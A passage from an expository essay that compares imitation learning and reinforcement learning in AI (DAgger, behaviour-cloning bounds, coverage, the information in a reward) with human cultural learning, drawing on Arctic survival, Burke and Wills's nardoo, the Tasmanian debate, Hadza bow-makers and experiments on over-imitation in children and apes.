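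Suppose a clone has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step and never recovers from one. It spoils about 5 steps of a 100-step task on average, and about 19 steps of a 200-step task, so doubling the length almost quadruples the number of spoiled steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). DAgger first trains a policy by ordinary cloning. The policy then performs the task, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action she would have taken. The algorithm adds these labelled situations to the data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats. In the case of driving, the data soon include examples of the car on the verge and how the expert would steer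 back.

With enough rounds of training, the extra cost is at most about uTε, plus a constant. Here T is the length of the task, ε is the error rate in the situations that the learner's own policies encounter, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can steer the car back onto the road in a few steps, u is small and the bound grows linearly with T. But if a wrong action can send the car over a cliff, even the expert cannot recover, so u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

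DAgger outperformed earlier methods in tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. It is closer to instruction than to imitation, because the expert responds to the learner's own mistakes. This demands more of the expert, who has to be available throughout training and know what to do in situations she would never have got into herself. The people who wrote the text used for pretraining do not respond to the learner's mistakes in this way.

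### When cloning is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic bound on compounding errors is too pessimistic for a common form of cloning. They analysed the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy by log(1/π(a|s)) whenever the expert takes action a in situation s. Developers use the same loss to pretrain language models. These models write thousands of tokens without a human expert correcting each one, which would be surprising if errors compounded quadratically.

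The result rests on three main assumptions:

- The expert always takes the same action in the same situation.
- The set of policies that the learner can choose from includes the expert's.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do.

Let n be the number of demonstrations, |Π| the number of policies to choose from, and R the largest possible total reward. With probability 1 − δ, the clone's expected reward then falls short of the expert's by at most

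8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n.

The bound on the shortfall, as a fraction of R, doesn't depend on the length of the task. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 1.4% of R, whether the task has 100 steps or 1,000.

The older argument starts from the average error rate per step, whereas Foster and his co-authors bound the probability that the clone departs from the expert at any point in a run. Training with the logarithmic loss keeps this probability below roughly a constant times ln|Π|/n, however long the run is. Until their first disagreement, the clone and the expert take the same actions and so encounter the same situations. Any unfamiliar situations the clone meets after that cannot raise the probability. A run in which the clone departs from the expert loses at most R.

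A clone that errs on 1% of steps still finishes only 37% of 100-step tasks without an error. The theorem changes the estimate of how many demonstrations it takes to reach a low enough error rate. For a lock, where R is 1, longer tasks need not require more demonstrations. Where every step has its own reward, R grows with T, so the shortfall grows linearly with T. Foster and colleagues also prove that under these assumptions no method can improve on this linear growth in general, even if an expert is available to correct the learner.

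The conclusions are weaker if the expert sometimes acts differently in the same situation, just as different writers continue the same sentence in different ways. Halving the shortfall may then take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice. If every step also has its own reward, the number of demonstrations can again grow with T².

In the experiments, clones of policies trained by RL controlled a simulated walking robot and played the Atari game BeamRider. Their normalised shortfall did not increase with the length of the task. Human demonstrators may be harder to clone. A driver, for example, can react to a siren that the learner's cameras don't record, and then no policy available to the learner matches the driver's. DAgger may still help when the assumptions fail. The instability that other researchers have seen in cloning is probably real, according to the paper.

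### Coverage and the price of later RL

Patel's argument that RL needs pretraining to get started depends on coverage. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure this with a coverage coefficient,

C = max π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x),

where π₀(y|x) is the probability that the base model gives answer y to prompt x, and π* is the best policy, allowing for a penalty on moving far from the base model. The maximum is over all prompts and answers. C is roughly the number of answers one must draw from the base model before a good one turns up. If the penalty is small, C for the lock is close to the average number of attempts, about 1.05 million for the random guesser and about 3 for the learner with the 0.9 prior.

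The paper distinguishes the number of answers that the learner submits for a reward from the number that it generates. The learner can learn from few rewards even without good coverage. Suppose that the score of any answer is a weighted sum of 20 measurable features. The scores of 20 well-chosen answers, if they contain no noise, are enough to calculate the weights and therefore the score of every possible answer, even if the learner has never produced a good one.

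Coverage matters when the learner has to produce one. By the main theorem, on the hardest problems with a given C, the learner must generate a number of samples proportional to C, up to a ceiling that depends mainly on the penalty. This bound does not apply if the learner obtains rewards for at least an eighth of all possible answers. In the proof, only one hidden answer earns the high reward. The learner can draw from the base model until that answer appears, or search through adjusted versions of the model for one that produces it. With many parameters, that search takes exponentially long.

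Common RL methods request rewards for whatever answers the current policy produces, so poor coverage can make them need a great many rewards as well as more computation. The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many answers from the base model and requests rewards only for those whose features differ enough from the answers it has already scored. It therefore needs few rewards even when C is large, although its computation still grows with C.

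These theorems apply to a simplified kind of model, comparable to a network in which only the last layer can change. For such models, poor coverage makes RL require more training but doesn't make any answer impossible to learn. Training might be practical with a C of a million if the answers are short and the questions important, but not with a C of 10⁶⁰.

Foster and colleagues show that a learner which explores token by token can sometimes replace C with a similar ratio for single tokens. For a learner guessing randomly at the lock, the ratio is 4 for a single step and about a million for the whole combination. But the smaller ratio applies only if the learner can predict the eventual reward from features of a partial answer, which is impossible with a partly entered combination.

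### Why predicting text tends to produce coverage

*The Coverage Principle* asks why pretraining should produce good coverage at all, since its objective is only to predict the next token. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a coverage profile,

Cov_N = the probability that π_D(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N,

where π_D is the distribution of the training data, π̂ is the trained model, and y is an answer drawn from the data. It is the share of such answers that the model makes at least N times too rare, so a low value is good.

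The paper proves that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N, a procedure that draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose that 10% of the answers in the data are correct, and that the model gives 1% of all answers in the data less than a hundredth of the probability they have there. Best-of-N with about 1,000 draws then fails on at most about 10% of prompts. The claim for RL is less firm, because the paper says only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary.

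Cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of pretraining, can rank models differently from coverage because it reflects the average logarithm of the ratio above, while coverage depends on the extremes. Suppose one model makes every good answer twice as rare as it should be, for an average of ln 2, or 0.69. A second model is perfect on 99% of prompts but makes good answers to the rest e⁵⁰ times too rare, for an average of 0.5. The second model has the lower loss, but a few extra draws make up for the first model's error on every prompt, while no realistic number of draws will produce a good answer to the second model's last 1%.

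The main theorem shows that training with the logarithmic loss still favours coverage. If a model makes a training answer N times too rare, its score on that answer falls by log N. A model that did this for many training answers would score so badly that training would select a different model. The guarantee improves as N grows and, unlike guarantees based on the average, need not get worse for longer answers. In experiments on a graph reasoning task, the average error grew in proportion to the length of the answer, while the coverage profile did not. Coverage also sometimes got worse late in training while the average kept improving, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss is not always the best starting point for RL.

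The theorem describes a model that fits its training data as well as possible. In a simplified linear model, Chen and colleagues found that ordinary step-by-step training can lose coverage on long sequences, and that rescaling each update fixes this.

They also assume that the training data contain good answers to the task with reasonable probability. Pretraining therefore passes on the coverage already in the human record. This supports Patel's claim that human text gets RL started, but it doesn't guarantee coverage of the new theorems and technologies that interest Silver and Sutton. A model might still cover an answer that nobody has written if each step is familiar, just as a learner with the 0.9 prior can open a lock without having seen the whole combination. Experiments are needed to determine how far RL takes real language models beyond their base models.

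### The information in a reward

The difficulty of learning from sparse reward can also be expressed in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its outcome carries on average

p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits.

This is largest when p is one half, where it equals 1. The learner gains very little information from a failure that was almost certain. A demonstration of the ten-step lock provides up to 20 bits, two for each choice among four options, but less if the learner could already guess some of it.

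| Probability given to each right step | Chance of opening the lock | Bits from one outcome | Bits from one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (no prior) | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.00002 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.011 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.93 | 1.5 |

At 0.00002 bits per attempt, collecting 20 bits takes about a million attempts, which agrees with the earlier calculation. A demonstration therefore replaces about a million outcomes for the learner without a prior, but fewer than two for the learner with the 0.9 prior. Prior knowledge makes each reward more informative as well as reducing how much remains to be learned.

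Alan Turing made a version of this argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He proposed that engineers simulate a child's mind and educate it, instead of writing a program to simulate an adult's. He supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He expected rewards and punishments to be only part of the education, because if the teacher had no other way to communicate, the amount of information reaching the pupil could not exceed the number of rewards and punishments applied.

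Turing gave the example of a child who must discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. If each word takes ten bits to specify, a poem of 250 words requires at least 2,500 yes-or-no answers. He concluded that the teacher also needed unemotional channels of communication, such as a language for giving the machine orders. Rewards could teach the machine to obey these orders, which would carry most of the information.

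Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied similar reasoning to language models in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from one token of pretraining. Ord estimated that a token provides about 3 bits once the model predicts well. A pass-or-fail RL episode provides at most 1 bit and may take more than 10,000 tokens. For AI agents' long tasks, he thought a million tokens per episode was a reasonable guess. Overall, he estimated that RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining.

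Ord notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. Giving partial credit can raise the limit for RL. Information also differs in value. Much of what pretraining offers is detail such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, while information about whether a model succeeded at a task is nearly always relevant to that task. A single bit can be valuable if it determines which of two habits a model uses in every later problem.

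Ord suspects that the shortage of information makes RL narrow. He points out that a system can become superhuman at Go and still be unable to play noughts and crosses against a child. But that system had trained only on Go, so its narrowness doesn't show what RL would do with more varied tasks. Sutton made a similar point when Patel put Ord's concern to him. He said the developers had not been trying to build one agent for every game.

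Sutton's main reply to the information argument is that reward was never meant to be the agent's only source of information. The agent he described to Patel has a policy, a value function that predicts long-term success, a perception component that works out the agent's current situation, and a world model, which he calls a transition model. The transition model learns from everything the agent senses, and reward is a small but crucial part of what it predicts. An agent that spends a day failing at a task may see only one failed outcome, but it can check thousands of predictions along the way.

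This reply answers Ord's objection to learning from reward alone. It also makes Sutton's agent more like a language model in pretraining, because both would get most of their information by predicting what comes next. Sutton's distinction between predicting events and predicting what people say still applies. Patel accepts that animals learn from everything they observe and suggests that language models might train on all their observations too, although researchers have told him that the simplest version of this doesn't work well.

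Learning to predict observations helps an agent more when the observations are relevant to its goal. An agent trying to open a combination lock would soon find the combination if the lock clicked after each correct choice. Without the clicks, it would still have to guess, even if it could predict how every dial feels.

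## Field and historical evidence on inherited know-how

Anthropologists study the occasional cases in which people had to manage without inherited know-how, because they were stranded in an unfamiliar country or because no one left in their group knew how to build a boat. They use these cases to test whether people could work out for themselves what they normally learn from others. People in this position are like the learner who has seen no demonstration of the ten-step lock and needs about a million attempts to open it, when a single demonstration would be enough to open it at once.

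Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) argues that people can live in so many habitats because of the technologies and social arrangements that cultures accumulate, not because individuals are clever. This summary of its thesis comes from *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (Clarke and Heyes, 2016), a broadly sympathetic review.

### Surviving an Arctic winter

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, ask readers to imagine being alone on a beach on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in November. Winter months there average between −25 and −35 °C. The Inuit there wore parkas made from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They sewed with caribou-sinew thread, using bone needles so fine that the holes were narrower than the thread. There were no trees, so they burned seal fat in soapstone lamps with moss wicks.

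They had to hunt seals to get the fat. A hunter looked for a breathing hole under snow, which muffled his footsteps. He broke the icy cover, smelled the hole to check that a seal still used it, and used a curved piece of antler to feel the shape of the chamber below. Then he covered most of the hole with snow, fixed a bit of down over the gap and waited, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. His harpoon had a detachable head on a line, so he could hold on until the seal tired.

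Boyd and his co-authors claim that no individual could invent all the skills like these in a lifetime, and that the people who use them often don't know why they work. An archer who sees that his uncle's bow shoots farther may copy its thickness, taper and sinew plaiting, and he will get a better bow even if only the plaiting matters.

Complexity alone doesn't prove the first claim. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, the same three authors note that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of organisms that lack cultural learning. Natural selection can also produce elaborate designs, but it works slowly, and Boyd and his co-authors cite evidence that local genetic change played only a small part in people's spread around the world. That leaves individual ingenuity as the main rival explanation.

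### Explorers who starved

In 1845, Sir John Franklin took two ships to look for the Northwest Passage, with a large library and enough food for three years. Ice trapped them at King William Island. When food ran short, the crew abandoned the ships and tried to walk out. Boyd points out in *Culture* that all 129 men died, mainly from starvation and scurvy, in a region where Inuit had lived for at least 700 years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903–04. He sought out the local Netsilik Inuit, learned from them how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and went on to complete the passage.

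The comparison between Franklin and Amundsen isn't controlled. Amundsen had a far smaller crew to feed, and lead from tinned food may have weakened Franklin's men. Boyd and colleagues stress that the British had two years to learn, but a crew with three years of food had little reason to practise seal hunting until late in the expedition. Amundsen's success is better evidence than Franklin's failure, because it shows that an outsider could acquire the skills quickly once he had people to learn from.

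The other famous case comes from Australia. In 1861, Robert O'Hara Burke, William John Wills and John King returned from the north of the continent to their depot at Cooper's Creek and found it deserted. The local Yandruwandha people gave them bread made from nardoo, a fern with hard, starchy spore cases. Wills recorded it in his diary on 7 May, according to the National Library of Australia's *Inland adventures*. After the Yandruwandha moved on, the three men gathered nardoo themselves, and it became their main food. Wills wrote that "starvation on nardoo is by no means unpleasant, but for the weakness one feels". He and Burke died. King was rescued but had permanent nerve damage in both legs, according to a blog post, *dispatches from fern frontier* (2006).

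Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and a lack of B1 causes beriberi. The Australian Native Plants Society explains that Aboriginal people ground the spore cases and mixed the flour with a lot of water, which washes away or dilutes the enzyme. State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides* says the explorers tried to copy the cakes without knowing that this step mattered. The Australian National Botanic Gardens' *Aboriginal Plant Use in SE Australia* describes a different method from north-west Victoria, where people roasted the cases, threw them away and ground only the spores.

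The explorers therefore failed more at copying than at inventing. They judged the result by whether it satisfied their hunger, which it did.

But the missing step may not explain everything. The diary records what the men ate and how weak they became, but others diagnosed beriberi only long afterwards. Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens' *Burke and Wills and Nardoo* calls the diagnosis only probable. It adds that the Yandruwandha's preparation neutralised just part of the enzyme, and that their varied diet supplied the vitamins they needed. Even well-made nardoo might not have kept three men healthy if they ate little else. Burke had also rudely refused gifts of food because he disliked depending on people he considered inferior.

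Boyd and his co-authors say that such disasters have happened many times, but they don't count the stranded parties that managed. The cases show that capable, desperate adults can fail to work out in months or years what their neighbours know, but not how often this happens.

### Practices whose benefits are hard to see

Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it edible by extensive leaching and toasting. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* takes this example from Henrich. Over the long term, cyanide does serious harm even in amounts too small to taste. If a cook stopped processing the manioc as soon as the bitterness had gone, the meal would seem fine, but the family might fall ill much later.

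Even an observant cook would struggle to learn from experience that the last step prevents illness. If skipping it raised the share of people who become ill within ten years from 5% to 10%, to use illustrative figures, a household of six would expect 0.6 cases instead of 0.3. A researcher would have to follow more than 400 people on each recipe to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Copying every step is better here, because a critical social learner who checks her copy by taste would drop the last one and teach her children the shorter recipe.

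The chemistry shows that taste is not enough, but finding out what cooks believe about each step requires asking them. Boyd and colleagues report that researchers in Fiji asked women about a similar practice. Women there avoid certain marine species during pregnancy and breastfeeding, which reduces fish poisoning. They all observe the same taboos but give quite different reasons for them, and they tend to learn the taboos from prestigious women. This is good evidence that a useful practice can spread without a shared understanding of why it works.

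The same willingness to copy can spread harmful practices. Boyd and his co-authors accept that people will adopt common beliefs that do them no good, as long as the beliefs are not plainly false or harmful.

### The Polar Inuit

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland lost several technologies and later regained them. The explorers Elisha Kane and Isaac Hayes, who wintered with them in 1853 and 1861, reported that the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, bows or leisters, the three-pronged spears other Inuit used for fishing. Their snow houses lacked the long entrance that keeps heat in. They could not hunt caribou, could hunt seals for only part of the year, and caught few char from their streams.

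According to Boyd and his co-authors, an epidemic in the 1820s had apparently killed the older people who knew how to make these things. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions, so they also lost the examples they could have copied. In about 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived, and the Polar Inuit adopted the missing tools immediately.

Reports from two visitors show that the tools were absent. The migrants probably reintroduced the kayak, because Polar Inuit kayaks around 1900 resembled the large, wide kayaks of Baffin Island and not the sleek ones of West Greenland. Over the next half-century, the design converged on the West Greenland form.

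The epidemic's role is less certain, and so is the harm caused by losing the tools. The population fell while the tools were missing and grew after they returned, but disease could have caused some of the fall, and newcomers some of the growth. Still, people took up the tools quickly, which suggests that they had wanted them and had the materials.

This case is stronger evidence than the explorers' deaths because the Polar Inuit were experienced Arctic hunters in their own country. They remembered kayaks and bows, so they knew what they were trying to make, and they could tell a bad bow from its first shot. Yet nobody recovered the designs in about forty years. We don't know how often anyone tried, and a small, hungry group may have had little time or driftwood to spare for failed boats.

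### Tasmania and population size

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia 10,000 to 12,000 years ago. Henrich attributes the island's later loss of technology to a population too small to keep producing learners as good as its best experts.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, found little in the archaeology to support him. The bone point is the only type of artefact that Tasmanians demonstrably stopped making. They gave it up around 4,000 years ago, at least 6,000 years after they became isolated. To make one, they broke a long bone and rubbed the end on something rough. They continued to make woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, which are all harder to make. If a shortage of experts had caused the loss, the hardest skills should have disappeared first. The archaeological record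 doesn't show why people abandoned the bone point.

The critique also disputes the general link between population size and complex technology. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside a rival explanation, such as environmental risk, and only two supported the link. One of the critics, Mark Collard, had himself found evidence for it in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), which reported that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups. But larger societies also have more specialists, who can spend their time practising one craft, and this could produce the same pattern.

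Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the negative studies had used census figures. The theory concerns the number of people who share information, and those people may belong to several neighbouring groups. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test until someone measures contact between groups.

The two sides also disagreed about whom people copy. Vaesen and colleagues cited field studies in which children learn mostly from their parents, whereas Henrich had assumed that everyone copies the best performer. Henrich's side replied that people start with their parents and later learn from anyone who does better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters. Henrich's model gives the same critical population size even if learners copy the best performer only occasionally, but this version assumes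 that people who copy their parents lose no skill on average.

Henrich and his co-authors left the Tasmanian archaeology for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on it. That may be right, but it leaves the objection to the Tasmanian case unanswered. The objection does not affect the argument from King William Island, since people could depend on inherited skills whether or not small populations tend to lose them.

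### Pinker's cognitive niche

The psychologist Steven Pinker attributes much more to individual reasoning. In *The cognitive niche* (2010), he argues that plants and animals evolve their defences over many generations, while people find ways around them within a lifetime. He credits this to people's intuitive theories of objects, forces, living things and other minds. People devise a trap or a poison in their heads, try it, and adjust it based on the results. This resembles the planning in Silver and Sutton's programme.

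Pinker illustrates the idea with the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by the insects at its entrance. They smoke it with slow-burning crust from old termite nests, seal the other exits where smoke comes out, and listen at the ground for movement. Once, after they had dug several holes without finding the armadillo, a man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it. His companions heard where the knot was, dug there, and found the armadillo.

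Pinker thinks the hunters inherited some of this and improvised the rest. The vine looks like improvisation, although an observer could hardly know whether the man had seen somebody do it before. In either case, the hunters used it only after the usual method had failed.

Pinker accepts that inherited technology is important, and says the Inuit depended on parkas, kayaks and harpoons to live in the far north. He disagrees with Boyd and his co-authors about how such designs arise and what people pass on. If people arrive at designs mainly by reasoning, makers should generally know why a design is good and pass on that understanding with it, whereas they may understand little if designs improve mainly because people copy whatever succeeds.

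Gärdenfors and Lombard (2018), in *Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies*, support the emphasis on reasoning. They distinguish seven grades of causal thinking and analyse which ones various weapons require, from stabbing spears to poisoned arrows. This makes it plausible that inventors had to reason about causes, but we cannot tell from an ancient arrowhead whether its maker understood how it worked or had copied it from his father.

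### What Hadza bow-makers understand

Because living makers can answer questions, Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood studied the Hadza, foragers in northern Tanzania who get most of their meat with bows. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes how they interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers, aged 15 to 77, from five camps. They asked each man to predict how a small change would affect the arrow's speed or the bow's noise. For example, they asked whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or the same if the bow took more strength to draw, and what would happen if the string sat farther from the inside of the bow. They then compared the answers with engineering research.

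The Hadza bow-makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others, and cultural norms seemed to determine some of their design choices. No individuals stood out as especially knowledgeable. There was also no evidence that older men understood more, even though they had decades of practice, since Hadza boys start making their own bows as early as age three.

The result for age fits poorly with Pinker's view, because years of trying and adjusting bows should teach a man how they work, but it is not decisive. A sample of 64 has only about an even chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, and a man may feel when a bow is right without being able to answer a question about it. The men also understood some of the mechanics, which is compatible with Pinker's view, and Harris concluded that researchers should not treat the two theories as mutually exclusive. Today's bow-makers inherited the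 design, so their answers are weak evidence of how much its inventors understood. Researchers have to watch a technology change to find out whether it can improve while its makers fail to understand it, and this is easier in a laboratory.

Traditional makers can also recognise improvements. The Ju/'hoan San of Namibia make highly standardised hunting weapons, but *Traditional Glue, Adhesive and Poison Used for Composite Weapons by Ju/’hoan San* reports that they have readily replaced bone arrow points with metal ones and, more recently, organic quivers with plastic pipes.

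### How new techniques begin

Case records can show that some skills are out of reach for people who have nobody to learn from, so copying is more than Sutton's "small thing on top", at least for life in the Arctic. But the records rarely show how the first inventors succeeded. Nobody recorded, for example, who first leached manioc or how many people fell ill before the recipe was complete. They also provide no measure of how much of a finished technique came from reasoning, trial and error, or copying.

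The kayak keel is a rare exception, because its invention is on record. When West Greenland hunters acquired guns, they found that a kayak veered off course before they could aim. In 1824, as Boyd and colleagues recount, a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his boat, which did not help. He then attached a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of the rudders on European ships. It was noisy and its fastenings tended to fail, but younger hunters copied it. Embarrassed by their crude versions, they hid them below the waterline, where they turned out to work. Small improvements over the next fifty years produced the modern keel.

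Reimer had a goal and ran experiments, as Pinker would expect. But he took his best idea from someone else's boat, and the decisive change came from people who copied him badly and weren't trying to improve anything. It is hard to say whether the experiments, the borrowed idea or the copying errors contributed most.

Recent work also tends to treat cultural learning and trial and error as complementary. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, a 2025 paper covering the last 3.3 million years, argues that trial and error works best within a structure that a culture provides, such as an apprenticeship. A 2026 modelling paper, *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, finds that social learning becomes established only among agents of intermediate ability. Very capable agents have little need for it, and the least capable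 do nothing reliable enough to be worth copying.

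## Experiments on imitation in infants and other animals

Experimenters can control what a learner sees before it attempts a task, then compare it with learners that saw no demonstration. These comparisons can test Sutton's claims that infants learn by trying things and that imitation is not a basic process of animal learning.

### Newborn imitation

A baby who copies an adult sticking out their tongue matches a movement she can see to one she can only feel. Psychologists call this the correspondence problem and, according to *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains*, still disagree about how the brain solves it. If babies could solve it at birth, that would be good evidence that imitation is a basic ability.

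Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported in 1977 that newborns imitate. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* describes one of their experiments, with babies aged 12 to 17 days. An adult kept a blank face for 90 seconds, then made a gesture four times in 15 seconds, such as opening the mouth or sticking out the tongue, and gave the baby 20 seconds to respond. Six graduate students who didn't know which gesture the baby had seen watched the videotape and ranked the possible gestures by likelihood. They favoured the gesture the adult had made.

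Babies also stick out their tongues when something excites them, so a baby who finds a moving tongue exciting can appear to be imitating it. Testing many gestures helps guard against this mistake. In 2016, Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 babies on eleven gestures at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. The babies were just as likely to make a gesture after seeing a different one as after seeing the same one. According to *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, Meltzoff and others re-analysed the data and found imitation of tongue protrusion. They also argued that the other gestures were unsuitable for testing newborns. The same paper notes that most of the studies with negative results tested babies more than a week old. But Meltzoff and Moore's babies were also more than a week old, so age alone cannot explain the disagreement.

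Jacqueline Davis and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2016 study, combined 336 results in *Does Neonatal Imitation Exist?* (2021). On average, the results favoured imitation by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but they varied widely. None of 13 differences in method explained the variation, but differences between research groups did. Either some laboratories have a good technique that nobody has identified, or their choices about testing and scoring produced the effect.

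The dispute matters less for Sutton's argument than it might seem, because newborns can already stick out their tongues and would not learn to do anything new by copying the gesture.

### How parents shape babbling

Babbling is a better test, because it leads to a skill that babies lack. In *Social Interaction Shapes Babbling*, Michael Goldstein, Andrew King and Meredith West (2003) asked one group of mothers to smile at their eight-month-olds, move closer and touch them as soon as the babies made a sound. A second group of mothers did the same things on a timetable taken from the first, so their babies received as much attention, but not in response to their own sounds. Only the babies whose mothers responded promptly began to make more speech-like sounds, and the change lasted after the mothers stopped following the instructions.

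The mothers' smiles and touches contained no sounds to copy, so the babies were learning from consequences, as Sutton says. But those consequences came from people who could already talk. *A hypothesis on a role of oxytocin in the social mechanisms* describes a loop in which adults respond more often to speech-like sounds, and a child who gets a response is more likely to make another such sound. A learner can therefore acquire culture through rewards, without copying anything.

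Approval can strengthen only sounds that a baby already makes, though, and no baby learns to say "caterpillar" without having heard the word. Parents may also help mainly by getting their young to practise more. Greater sac-winged bat pups babble too, and *Maternal behavior influences vocal practice and learning processes* found that mothers' behaviour increased how much the pups practised but did not directly correlate with how many kinds of syllable they ended up with.

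### Copying useless steps

By the age of three, children copy even actions that seem unnecessary. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed three- and four-year-old children and young chimpanzees how to get a treat out of a puzzle box. The demonstrator pushed a stick into a hole in the top, where a barrier kept it away from the treat, and then into an opening at the front, where it could reach the treat. When the box was opaque, both species tended to copy everything, which was reasonable because they couldn't see what the stick did. When the box was transparent, the chimpanzees left out the useless steps but the children still copied them. Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues review 54 studies of this behaviour in *‘Over-imitation’*.

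Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried to train children out of copying unnecessary actions. An experimenter first taught 63 children aged three to five to spot such actions. For example, he tapped a plastic jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised children who said that the feather was silly. He then opened transparent puzzle objects that the children had never seen, again adding useless steps, and left the room so that each child could open them alone. A separate group of 62 children, who had seen no demonstration, mostly ignored the useless mechanisms. Seeing a demonstration multiplied the odds that a child would operate a useless mechanism by 147 for one object, 22 for another and 5 for a third. Children who had done best in the training copied just as much as the rest.

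The experimenter later pretended that the study was over. He said he was worried that his assistant had forgotten to put the toys back inside the objects, and asked the child to check while he hurried to prepare for someone else. Copying did not fall significantly on two of the objects, and although it fell on the third, the children still used the useless mechanism four times as often as children who had seen no demonstration. In another experiment in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, he told 29 children beforehand that he might do something silly and that they shouldn't copy it. They copied about as often as before, but with so few children, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the warning.

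Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically assume that an adult's deliberate actions are necessary. Others think that children copy to please the adult or to join in. Hoehl and colleagues point out that a child in an experiment may repeat everything to show that she was paying attention. That can't be the whole explanation, because Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, found the same behaviour at Edinburgh Zoo among people who didn't know they were in an experiment. An accomplice posing as a visitor opened a puzzle box, and most of the children and adults who watched him copied every useless step. The two explanations may apply at different moments. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that children copied friendly and unfriendly models equally until they learned that the task had more than one solution, then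 preferred to copy the friendly ones.

A transparent box makes this habit look foolish, but many useful techniques, such as the preparation of manioc, are more like the opaque one.

### Copying an action and copying a result

Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees had learned something from the demonstrator, since they went for the treat by the route that worked. Psychologists distinguish imitation, in which the learner deliberately copies the actions, from emulation, in which she achieves the same result however she can. The apprentice who compared her lock with her elder's after every step, without seeing how he moved his fingers, was emulating him.

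Children do some of both. In Lyons and colleagues' study, one of the puzzle objects was a cage containing a basket. The adult turned the basket for no reason, sometimes by an awkward handle on top. Of the children who saw him use that handle and copied the useless turn, 78% found an easier way to grip the basket, reproducing what he did to the object with their own movements.

Some researchers think that apes never copy the know-how for a behaviour. According to this "zone of latent solutions" hypothesis, each ape reinvents what its neighbours do, perhaps because they draw its attention to the right place or object. Captive apes that had never seen a chimpanzee crack nuts have worked out how to do it, which supports the hypothesis. But a wild group of about 20 apes was given nuts and stones for more than a year and never cracked any, possibly because they did not want the nuts.

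### The three-stage puzzle

In 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues gave a puzzle box to groups of preschool children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys to test whether a group could build up a solution in stages. Sliding a door released a small reward, pressing a button so that the door slid further released a better one, and turning a dial released the best. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* explains that because each group's membership stayed fixed and everyone could try repeatedly, one member's discovery could become the next one's starting point.

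After 30 hours with the box, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage, and no capuchin had reached it after 53 hours. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children imitated one another, taught one another and shared rewards. According to *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, the researchers saw none of these behaviors at a similar level in the chimpanzees or monkeys. They proposed that cumulative culture depends on all of these abilities together. The experiment can't separate the effects of each ability, and the children could also talk, so it is hard to say how much imitation contributed by itself.

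### Chimpanzees and bumblebees that learned what they did not invent

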